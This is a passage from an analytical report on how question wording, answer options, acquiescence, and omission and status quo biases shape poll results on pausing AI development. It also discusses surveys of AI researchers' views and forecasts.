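### Putting a number on the delay

"Breakthroughs" is a vague word for what a pause might delay. One respondent may think of a better chatbot and another of a cure for a parent's illness. A pollster could be more specific by naming the treatment, saying how many years later it would arrive, or estimating how many people would die in the meantime.

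The description of a benefit affects how people rate it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The difference in technology probably explains little of this gap, because nearly equal shares thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI (60%) and superhuman AI (59%). People may find ending death less believable or less appealing than curing diseases.

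General praise for scientific progress is less popular still. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters an unattributed quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the enormous gains that AI-driven science would bring. 38% agreed with it and 18% disagreed. For a quotation about removing red tape to help American companies win, the figures were 35% and 21%. Agreeing with a whole quotation is more demanding than rating a short phrase, so vagueness doesn't explain all of the gap between 38% and 83%. But a poll that mentions only lost "progress" probably understates how much a named cure would matter to respondents.

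There appears to be no published experiment that randomly adds a forgone cure to a question about pausing AI. The experiments with articles on AI's benefits don't fill the gap, because readers learned what AI might achieve and not what a pause would take away. A suitable experiment would describe the same policy to everyone, such as a two-year worldwide pause on training more powerful models, and then vary what follows:

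| Arm | What respondents read next |
|---|---|
| No price | Nothing about costs or risks |
| Vague price | Medical breakthroughs would come later |
| Specific price | A treatment for Alzheimer's disease would come two years later, and 100,000 people would die who could have lived |
| Specific risk | The pause would prevent AI accidents that would kill 100,000 people |
| Price and risk | Both specific statements, in random order |

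The pollster would have to present the numbers as assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones. Comparing the vague wording with a question that mentions no downside would show whether a word like "breakthroughs" reduces support for a pause. Comparing the specific wording with the vague one would show how much polls such as Axios Harris miss by leaving out the details. To learn whether the disease, the delay or the deaths mattered most, the pollster would have to add them one at a time.

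The arms that state a risk make the comparison fair. Without them, if support collapsed when people read about 100,000 deaths from a delay, the result might show only that people dislike whichever policy a pollster links to a death toll. The two death tolls also need to be equally certain. A 1% chance of an accident that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as 100,000 certain deaths, but Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem showed that people treat a gamble and a sure thing differently. Even if the numbers match, respondents might judge deaths from waiting differently from deaths that AI causes.

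The experiment would need about 7,500 people in total to detect a five-point difference between any two arms. With that sample, it could also test whether stating a drawback of pausing or slowing AI matters less once people know the risk. That test compares two differences, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about seven points.

A pollster would learn more by varying the length of the delay than by stating a single figure. If some respondents read that the treatment would come six months later, others two years and others ten, the pollster could estimate the delay at which support for a pause falls below half. The same method would work for the length of China's lead.

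After answering, all respondents should also estimate how long a pause would actually delay new treatments. These estimates matter most in the group whose question mentioned no downside. If those people already expected a long delay and supported the pause anyway, existing polls have overstated support by less than their critics suppose. If they assumed a pause would have no downsides, the 67% support that Verasight found is support for a pause without downsides.

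## The answers on offer: agree or disagree, forced choices and middle options

Mentioning the threat from China cut support for limits on AI by 16 points in the America's New Majority Project poll, one of the largest shifts from an added argument. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the institute kept the ban as an option but changed the alternative.

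### One ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute described three approaches to likely voters. "No regulation" would place no requirements on AI systems and leave users responsible for any illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would make companies build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control. The third approach, a ban, would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Voters compared these approaches two at a time, then did the same with three policies on data centres in their own community.

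| Listed first | Listed second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation: 8% | Guardrails: 78% | 14% |
| No regulation: 17% | Ban on more powerful AI: 63% | 19% |
| Ban on more powerful AI: 21% | Guardrails: 66% | 13% |
| Data centres without AI rules: 21% | No new local data centres: 57% | 22% |
| Data centres without AI rules: 6% | Data centres with AI guardrails: 73% | 20% |
| No new local data centres: 38% | Data centres with AI guardrails: 47% | 15% |

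The AI Policy Institute's (2026) crosstabs, which break the results down by group, list all 1,007 respondents under each of the six questions. The institute refers elsewhere to "split-sample experiments", but it did not randomly assign these pairings.

When the same people answer two questions, the uncertainty depends on how many changed sides in each direction. If a share b chose the ban only against no regulation, and a share c chose it only against guardrails, the standard error of the drop is

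**√[ (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ]**

The institute hasn't published b and c. But even in the worst case, after allowing for weighting, the margin of error is about seven points on the 42-point drop for the AI ban and eight points on the 19-point drop for the data-centre ban, so chance can't explain either drop.

The order of the options might explain some of the drop in support for the bans. The option listed second won all six comparisons, so each ban won when it was listed second and lost when it was listed first. The institute describes its ordering as neutral but doesn't say whether it swapped the options for half of the respondents. If it didn't, and if listing an option second raised its support by about 10 points and listing it first lowered it by the same amount, order alone would explain the drop in support for the data centre ban. To explain the drop for the AI ban, the effect would have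 to be 21 points in each direction, which is implausible.

The descriptions also made guardrails more attractive. Voters read about measures that would prevent AI from evading human control, as if companies already knew how to do that. Many supporters of a ban want one because they doubt that companies can, and the AI Policy Institute itself notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. If the guardrails had been described as requiring companies to try, without guaranteeing success, more voters might have stayed with the ban. The guardrails for data centres appealed for a different reason, which was that they could include job protections such as retraining.

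Making people choose between two options seems to matter much less than what the options are. When the institute asked whether voters supported or opposed a formal safety review for advanced models, and gave an argument from each side, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. When voters chose between a formal review and "light-touch oversight", 68% chose the review and 20% the lighter approach. Opposing a review and preferring light-touch oversight are nearly the same position, so the results barely differ. By contrast, preferring guardrails to a ban is a very different view from preferring no rules to a ban.

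The alternative offered also affects who appears to support a ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, as did 63% of both graduates and non-graduates. When it was guardrails, 21% of both women and men chose the ban, but non-graduates were almost twice as likely as graduates to choose it (25% and 13%). Women's greater support in the earlier question therefore seems to reflect a stronger dislike of having no rules, which 10% of women and 26% of men chose.

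### How fixed preferences produce all three results

A drop from 63% to 21% doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose everyone with a view holds one of four fixed rankings:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share | Guardrails or none? | Ban or none? | Guardrails or ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, ban, none | 55% | Guardrails | Ban | Guardrails |
| Guardrails, none, ban | 12% | Guardrails | None | Guardrails |
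| Ban, guardrails, none | 24% | Guardrails | Ban | Ban |
| None, guardrails, ban | 9% | None | None | Guardrails |
| **Result** | | **91–9** | **79–21** | **76–24** |

These are the survey's actual results once unsure voters are left out.

This example assumes that nobody ranks guardrails last. That is reasonable if people see the approaches as running from lenient to strict. Someone who wants a ban would normally prefer some rules to none, and someone who wants no rules would normally prefer guardrails to a ban. Under that assumption, only one set of shares fits the answers. The 9% who chose no regulation over guardrails must rank no regulation first. Since 21% chose no regulation over the ban, another 12% must rank it second, behind guardrails. The 24% who chose the ban over guardrails must rank the ban first. The remaining 55% must rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation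 last.

Campaigners on opposite sides could each cite an accurate result from this population, because nearly four in five people prefer a ban to no regulation and about three in four prefer guardrails to a ban. A pollster who offered all three approaches at once would find 67% for guardrails, 24% for the ban and 9% for no regulation. That fits the view that people want safeguards rather than a halt, although 55% rank guardrails first and the ban second. The relevant figure for the ban is 24% if legislators are choosing between it and a bill with guardrails, but 79% if talks on guardrails have collapsed and the only alternative is no regulation.

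The totals don't prove that voters had such orderly preferences. Some may have given circular answers that no ranking can produce, such as choosing guardrails over no regulation, no regulation over the ban, and the ban over guardrails. The published totals are consistent with up to 30% of people having done so. The institute could count them, because it has each person's answers to all three questions. If those answers were unrelated to one another, about 10% of people would give circular answers, so a much lower share would suggest that voters were ranking the approaches.

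### Agreeing with a statement

The survey's highest figures came from statements presented without an alternative. Among voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address a serious risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

To disagree with the last statement, voters had to accept that companies might build smarter-than-human AI without being able to show they could control it, and only 8% disagreed. Agreeing committed voters to very little, because the institute didn't mention a law, a penalty or anyone to judge the demonstration. Since 82% agreed and 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% must have done both. The statement about Congress also combined a claim about the risk with a demand for action, so people who accepted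 only one had no accurate answer to choose.

Acquiescence could have raised all three totals, because agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of objections. The habit tends to be stronger among people with less education, but graduates agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI more often than other voters did (85% to 81%), which is weak evidence against acquiescence as the main cause. Including an opposite statement, such as one that companies should be free to build these systems before demonstrating control, would have been a better test.

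### Agreeing with opposite statements

The Sentience Institute, the research group behind the AIMS survey, included a pair of opposite statements in 2023. The pair helps explain why only 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, while 71% agreed with slowing it through public campaigns and 71% agreed with slowing it through regulation.

Part of that 22-point gap comes from how the researchers calculated the percentages. The agreement figures in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) leave out people with no opinion, but the 49% is a share of all respondents, including the 19% who weren't sure about the pace. Excluding them raises "too fast" to 60% and halves the gap.

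Acquiescence may explain much of the rest. It can affect the statements about campaigns and regulation, but not the question about pace, where "too fast" was one of several answers. Respondents also rated one statement supporting regulation that slows AI and another opposing it. Agreeing with both is inconsistent, but 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second, a total of 108%. If the same people gave an opinion on both statements, at least 8% agreed with both, and at most 63% agreed only with the supporting one.

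A fair number of people can acquiesce without shifting the averages much. The averages imply that acquiescence added only about 0.15 points to each on the seven-point scale. Suppose 15% of respondents "somewhat agreed" with both statements, which counts as 5 on the scale, and everyone else answered consistently. The two averages would then add up to 8.30 instead of 8, as they do in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. The other 85% would consist of 56% who supported the regulation, 22% who opposed it and 7% who were neutral.

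A majority would therefore still favour regulation that slows AI. Supporters' 34-point lead over opponents would also stay the same, because anyone who agrees with both statements adds equally to both totals. The puzzle about pace almost disappears, because about 60% of people with a view thought AI was moving too fast and a similar share consistently supported regulation to slow it.

The 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI and the 64% support for a ban on very large data centres look less reliable, because respondents had no opposite statements to rate. If 8% to 15% of them agreed with whatever they read, genuine support for each ban was between 48% and 56%.

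These corrections may be too large, because some people who agreed with both statements probably made a mistake. A hurried respondent could miss the word "oppose", or lose track of what it means to oppose a slowdown. Supporters of a slowdown who made this mistake would inflate the 37% but not the 71%.

The AIMS researchers also repeated YouGov's question on a six-month pause, which asked people whether they would "support or oppose" it. Naming both answers gives people less encouragement to agree, yet 69% of all respondents supported the pause. Acquiescence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason AIMS respondents supported slowing AI.

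Separate statements can capture mixed preferences better than a forced choice can, which is why the AIMS researchers used them. Many respondents supported both slowing AI and banning some kinds of it. A forced choice between a slowdown and a ban would have hidden that overlap. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute's comparison of a ban with guardrails doesn't show how many people would accept a ban as a second choice.

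### Questions with and without a middle

Balara reported a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, from 12–15 December 2025, in which eight in ten favoured careful development of AI to manage risks and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. There was no middle answer. In January 2024, Verasight had given 1,000 adults an argument for speeding AI up and another for slowing it down, then asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale:

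| Position on the scale | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 (speed up AI development) | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 28.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 6 | 8.8% |
| 7 (slow down AI development) | 24.0% |

Verasight counted the 47% who chose positions 5 to 7 as favouring a slowdown. If the people in the middle had been forced to choose and had split like everyone else, 66% would have favoured a slowdown. If all of them had favoured it, the share would have been 76%. Leaving out the middle option could therefore explain 19 points of the 33-point gap between Verasight's 47% and Fox's 80%, or 29 points under the second assumption.

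Other differences probably contributed. "Careful" is easier to support than "slow", because people can want care without wanting delay. Americans had also grown more worried between the two polls. In December 2025, 63% of voters Fox polled were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

A forced choice also hides how strongly people feel. About half of those on Verasight's slower side chose 5 or 6 instead of 7, but a two-way question would count everyone on that side the same. The midpoint is harder to interpret because Verasight labelled only the ends of the scale and offered no "not sure" answer. The 29% who chose it could include people who liked the current pace, people who found both arguments convincing and people with no opinion.

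Respondents distinguish between being neutral and being unsure when a poll offers both answers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 19% were "totally neutral" and 6% were not sure, close to the 20% and 4% in Rethink Priorities' poll on a pause. In the institute's comparisons of guardrails, a ban and no regulation, which had no neutral answer, between 13% and 19% were not sure. Some of these respondents may have had a view between the two options.

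A pollster can make the unsure share almost disappear by not offering "not sure" as an answer. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Voters aged 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%, and about 1% took neither side. When the AI Policy Institute asked a month later about working with other countries on shared safety standards, 19% of the same age group were not sure. The institute's question was longer and included arguments from both sides, but older voters are unlikely to have become that much less certain within a month.

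Leaving out "not sure" has the most effect on people who are less engaged in politics. In the AI Policy Institute's comparison of a ban with no regulation, 33% of people who voted for neither Donald Trump nor Kamala Harris in 2024 were unsure, compared with 20% of Trump voters and 16% of Harris voters. A forced choice would record these people as supporters or opponents of a ban. A pollster could find out which way they lean by offering "not sure" to a random half of the sample, much as Greenberg and Harris did with "about the right amount" in their question on military spending.

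## Whether a pause is judged as an action or as holding back

Even when a poll offers a balanced list of answers, respondents have to decide whether a pause means doing something or holding back. Psychologists have found that this distinction can affect people's choices even when the outcomes are the same. Omission bias makes people warier of acting than of holding back, and status quo bias makes them favour an option because it keeps things as they are. If these biases explained most answers about a pause, the polls would provide little evidence of how people weigh AI's dangers against its benefits.

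### The original experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu, but its side effects could kill. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would have accepted up to nine deaths in 10,000, but the average answer was 5.5. The average was similar, at 5.8, when they considered a state law requiring vaccination.

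Participants' answers depended on the cause of the deaths as well as the number. When vaccinated children would die only because the vaccine had failed to stop the flu, participants accepted about seven deaths in 10,000. They became more reluctant to vaccinate, accepting 4.4, after reading that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that no test could identify them, although the overall risk was unchanged. Ritov and Baron concluded that people hold back when something reminds them of missing information, even if they cannot get it. Questions about advanced AI nearly always involve missing information of this kind.

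Spranca, Minsk and Baron studied moral blame in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991). In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 65% judged silence less immoral than the recommendation. In a second version, the player was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent chose it on his own. Of the 33 people who thought the player's intentions were the same whether or not he made the recommendation, only 10 still judged the recommendation worse.

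Omission bias was weaker when participants rated decisions with known risks. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, while the treatment had a 15% chance. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of comparisons. The bias therefore reversed some judgments, but most people still preferred the lower risk.

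Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose from a plain list, while others read that the money was already in one of the investments. In a choice between two companies, 40% picked the riskier one from the plain list. That rose to 56% when the money was already there and fell to 37% when it was in the other company. Each group had fewer than 50 students, so the result for any single choice is uncertain. Across all the choices, the average pattern was:

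**share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in a plain list**

**share choosing it as an alternative to the status quo = 0.83 × its share in a plain list**

If half the students would pick an option from a plain list, about 59% would pick it if it were presented as the status quo, and about 41% if it were presented as the alternative.

### How well the findings have held up

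Participants in the tennis study read all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated it with 313 Americans who each read only one ending to a story. These participants again judged harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the action ending would judge more harshly than a random reader of the inaction ending about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

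Jamison and colleagues found that participants associated slightly more regret with inaction than with action. This weakens the explanation, assumed by many psychologists, that people avoid harmful actions because they expect to regret them more.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, puts the average omission bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It found some sign that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Respondents to a poll about a pause are making a decision, so omission bias probably affects their answers less than the tennis story suggests.

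Others doubt that the vaccination studies show a general bias. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned both the "omission" and the "bias". Jamison and colleagues describe part of their objection as being that participants had to balance changing death rates instead of making a clearer choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating. Another study, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found no omission bias. Participants rated the same physical conditions as equally severe whether the researchers called them symptoms of a disease or side effects of a vaccine.

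Status quo bias has replicated in most tests, but its size depends on the decision. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans. It measured the effect with Cohen's h, which is about 0.44 when the share choosing an option rises from 25% to 46%. Presenting an option as the status quo, rather than as an alternative to it, had an effect of at least 0.44 for a road safety budget, between 0.16 and 0.47 for investments and between 0.27 and 0.75 for jobs. It had little or no consistent effect for the colour of a new car.

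Xiao and colleagues suggested that the effect might have varied because some changes involve more cost and uncertainty than others. Changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas someone who changes jobs may have to move house and can't be sure of liking the new job. If they are right, part of what looks like bias is reasonable caution.

### Which option counts as doing nothing

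These findings support more than one prediction for polls on AI, because a pause can mean that the government acts to stop companies or that companies decline to build something new. The status quo can also mean either today's technology, which a pause would preserve, or today's speed of development, which a pause would end.

| How respondents see a pause | What they see as the status quo | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
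|---|---|---|---|
| Government stops companies | Today's technology | Continuing | Pausing |
| Government stops companies | Today's speed | Continuing | Continuing |
| Companies decline to build | Today's technology | Pausing | Pausing |
| Companies decline to build | Today's speed | Pausing | Continuing |

Omission bias may be stronger than status quo bias when the two conflict. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated them with scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. People preferred inaction even when it led to change. If that holds for AI, respondents' ideas about who would carry out a pause matter more than whether they think of the status quo as the current technology or the current speed of development.

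But people don't always prefer inaction. Ritov and Baron noted that omission bias can reverse when the decision-maker holds a position of responsibility, as a government does. In their *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), participants who didn't know how the decision would turn out judged changing a production process to be better than leaving it alone. Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* found that the difference between acting and not acting shrank or reversed for choices that led to the better of two outcomes. A question about possible harm may therefore produce more omission bias than one about benefits.

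The equations from the 1988 experiments give a rough idea of how much status quo bias could matter. Rethink Priorities found 67% support for a pause among people who took a side. The equations imply that, without any bias, support would have been 60% if they had all treated the pause as the status quo, and 81% if they had all treated continued development as the status quo. The equations are based on students' choices of investments and car colours, which are a poor guide to opinion on AI, but a bias of this size would leave a majority for the pause in either case.

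In the survey on AI that might have experiences of its own, the public preferred developers never building such systems to a government ban. This fits omission bias if people see a ban as more of an action, but they may instead distrust governments. They were also more favourable to developers "actively" trying to avoid building the systems than to developers never building them, although trying is a weaker commitment.

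### Not allowing and forbidding

The closest result from survey research dates from 1941, when Donald Rugg reported that 75% of Americans said the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said it should "forbid" them. Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later confirmed that the two verbs get different answers.

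*Not forbidding isn't allowing* reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attributes the gap to people who are indifferent. They don't want to forbid something or to endorse it, so they answer "no" to both questions. A pollster then counts them as opponents if the question says "allow" and as tolerant if it says "forbid". In Rugg's results, 54% would forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them, which leaves 21% who could have been indifferent. Another explanation, from *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, is that people translate the same attitude into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb. On that account, neither question is more valid than the other.

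Rugg's result does not carry over directly to the statement that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, which 82% of voters accepted. The statement resembles "not allow", and a ban resembles "forbid". However, people in Rugg's survey opposed the speeches by answering "no" to "allow", while voters supported the AI statement by agreeing with it. Someone who was indifferent and tended to answer "no" would therefore have lowered the total.

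To compare the two wordings fairly, pollsters would ask some respondents whether the government should allow companies to build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, and others whether the government should forbid it. Rugg's result suggests that more people would oppose allowing it than would support forbidding it. The gap might be much smaller than his 21 points, because fewer people may be indifferent to uncontrollable AI than to political speeches.

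### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias in an argument. Its main example was a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people think the treatment's consequences would be bad overall, but also think it would be bad to make everyone less intelligent. They must therefore believe the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few levels can have that property, so it would be a coincidence if today's were one of them. Bostrom and Ord ask such people for a reason to believe it is, and suspect status quo bias if they have none.

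Applied to the speed of AI development, the test mainly challenges the 19% to 27% of respondents in the 2026 polls who said the speed was about right. They reject both faster and slower development, but today's speed depends on investment, chip supply and competition between companies, and nobody chose it because it was best for society.

People who want AI slowed aren't defending the present speed, but they face a related question about how much slower it should go. Anyone who thinks slower is always better will end up supporting a halt, while someone who would stop at half of today's speed needs a reason for choosing that speed, such as that safety researchers could then keep up. A good reason would answer the challenge, because the person would be choosing the speed for its effects.

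Supporters of a pause have more to justify if the question is how powerful AI should be. Most would keep existing models but not build stronger ones. Unless they think AI weaker than today's would be better, they have to explain why today's level is the right place to stop.

One reply is that change is itself disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Similarly, withdrawing an AI model disrupts the work of people who rely on it, while never releasing a stronger one doesn't. A person can therefore oppose both withdrawing today's models and releasing stronger ones without thinking that today's models are ideal. Bostrom and Ord warn that it is easy to exaggerate this disruption, since it happens once and the benefits of a change may be permanent.

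Bostrom and Ord designed the Double Reversal Test to account for the disadvantages of changing the status quo. In an AI version, a person first considers whether, if cheaper chips were about to double the speed of development, it would be good to pass rules that kept it at today's speed. If so, the person then considers whether to keep those rules if chips later became scarce again and the rules would hold development to half of today's speed. Someone who would pass the rules and then keep them has a reason to support a slowdown now. The test can also favour acceleration, because someone who would subsidise AI during a chip shortage and continue the subsidies afterwards has a reason to want faster development today.

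Another reply is that a change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord accept this only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains, because an uncertain change may also turn out better than expected. But this comparison leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which is valuable when a mistake would be permanent.

Suppose a new AI system has a 60% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and a 40% chance of doing permanent harm worth −100. Building it now is worth 20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If a year's delay would cut the benefit to 90 but reveal whether the system was safe, developers could wait and build it only if it was safe, which would be worth 54 on average (0.6 × 90). Someone who weighed only the outcomes would choose the delay, even though building immediately has a positive expected value.

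The argument depends on researchers learning something during the delay. If they learned nothing in that year, building the system afterwards would be worth only 14 (0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100), and it would have been better not to wait. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a delayed cure reaches them. Pollsters could therefore ask supporters of a pause what they expect researchers to learn from it. Supporters who expect researchers to learn a lot may be cautious without being biased.

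Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one than a narrow range is. It is therefore much less suspicious for someone to prefer today's speed to both a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration than to reject a 5% change in either direction.

### Testing action and inaction on AI

None of the best-known polls on slowing AI has randomly varied whether the same pause results from action or inaction, though a less prominent study may have done so. A pollster could adapt Ritov and Baron's method by describing an imaginary country and randomly giving respondents one of four situations:

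| Situation now | If parliament does nothing | What a two-year pause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are training more powerful AI | Training continues | Parliament must stop it |
| Companies are training more powerful AI | Their licences expire and training stops | Parliament must leave the law alone |
| A pause is already in force | The pause expires and training resumes | Parliament must extend the pause |
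| A pause is already in force | The pause continues for two years | Parliament must leave the law alone |

All respondents would read the same risks and benefits, then choose between passing a bill and leaving the law alone. Omission bias would raise support for a pause in the two situations where the pause needs no vote. Status quo bias would raise support where a pause is already in force. With 3,000 respondents, the pollster would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either kind, before allowing for weighting.

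Asking only whether respondents support the bill could hide omission bias, because acquiescence would push them towards action. Respondents might also assume that earlier lawmakers had a good reason for letting the licences or the pause expire. To prevent this, the pollster could explain that the expiry date came from an unrelated rule.

A separate test could measure how much the speed people prefer for AI development depends on the current speed. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had students divide water between a town and farmers during a drought, after telling them how much a previous official had given the town. The students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. A pollster could tell some respondents that AI companies in an imaginary country release a more powerful model every six months, and others that they do so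 every two years. Both groups would then say how often companies should release one. If the first group chose much shorter intervals, "too fast" in an ordinary poll would partly mean faster than people are used to.

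## What AI researchers, company leaders and officials say

AI researchers know far more than most poll respondents about how fast the field is moving. Yet in 2023 they were more divided than the public about its speed, and changes in question wording shifted some of their forecasts by decades.

### The speed researchers prefer

In October 2023, seven months after the open letter on a pause, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In total, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working email addresses. They kept the invitations vague about the subject and offered $50, so that people with strong opinions on AI risk would not be much more likely to reply than others. They checked for non-response bias and found no sign of a large one.

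Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of those who answered, 27% chose the current speed, 35% chose slower progress (including 5% who chose much slower), and 38% chose faster progress (including 16% who chose much faster). In the AIMS survey of the US public a few months earlier, 49% said the pace was too fast and only 2.5% said it was too slow. The researchers were far more favorable to acceleration, but they were asked to choose an ideal pace, while AIMS respondents judged the existing one. The researchers also had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which should have made slower progress more attractive by removing the worry that rivals would carry on. Grace and colleagues named no policy, so a researcher who chose "somewhat slower" may still have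 opposed every law that could slow progress.

In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, but if their views were similar, at least 35% wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

Researchers were less divided in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. The results appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of the field. Francesca Rossi, the society's outgoing president, led the report, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). By contrast, in a Future of Life Institute survey later that year, just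 under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety was proven.

Part of the contrast may come from the word "research". A pause on research sounds broader than the 2023 letter's pause on the largest training runs, and it would stop the respondents' own work. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so most of them probably had no part in training the largest models. Fewer of them might have opposed a pause limited to those models.

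Like many members of the public, the AAAI respondents accepted strong controls more readily than a halt. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any artificial general intelligence that private companies developed. Van der Weij notes that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly.

Opinion may have shifted by late 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier systems, the most advanced ones. That is at least 15 points above the share who preferred slower progress in 2023. Three years of rapid advances could easily have changed researchers' minds, but the size of any real change is uncertain because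 the new figure combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, and it concerns frontier systems instead of AI progress in general.

Results may also depend on which researchers reply. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical that such automation would lead to explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies were. A survey answered mostly by academics could therefore show less concern than one answered mostly by company staff, even with identical questions.

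### How far wording moves expert forecasts

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions of several questions. Their clearest result concerns the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Half of the respondents got the fixed-years version, in which they gave the chance that such machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got the fixed-probabilities version, in which they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In both versions, the answers are three points on a curve showing the chance a person gives to the machines being feasible within any given number of years. A person with a settled forecast would have the same curve either way, so this is close to a pure case of equivalence framing.

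Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

**average F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n**

The forecast is the value of t at which this average reaches 50%. It was 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. The two halves of the sample therefore differed on whether the machines would probably be feasible within 20 years.

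This 17-year gap is larger than the drop that attracted attention when the survey came out, when the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier than in 2022, from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys combined the two versions of the question, so wording does not explain the drop. Even the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. Hints in the wording of each version may explain the gap. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years may make the nearer dates look like the bold choice, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will eventually reach 90%.

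The gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations was even larger. The combined forecast for machines that could do every task was 2047, but for machines that could do every occupation it was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the researchers who answered about occupations had first considered when truck drivers, surgeons and others could be replaced, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues can't tell how much of the 69-year gap came from each difference.

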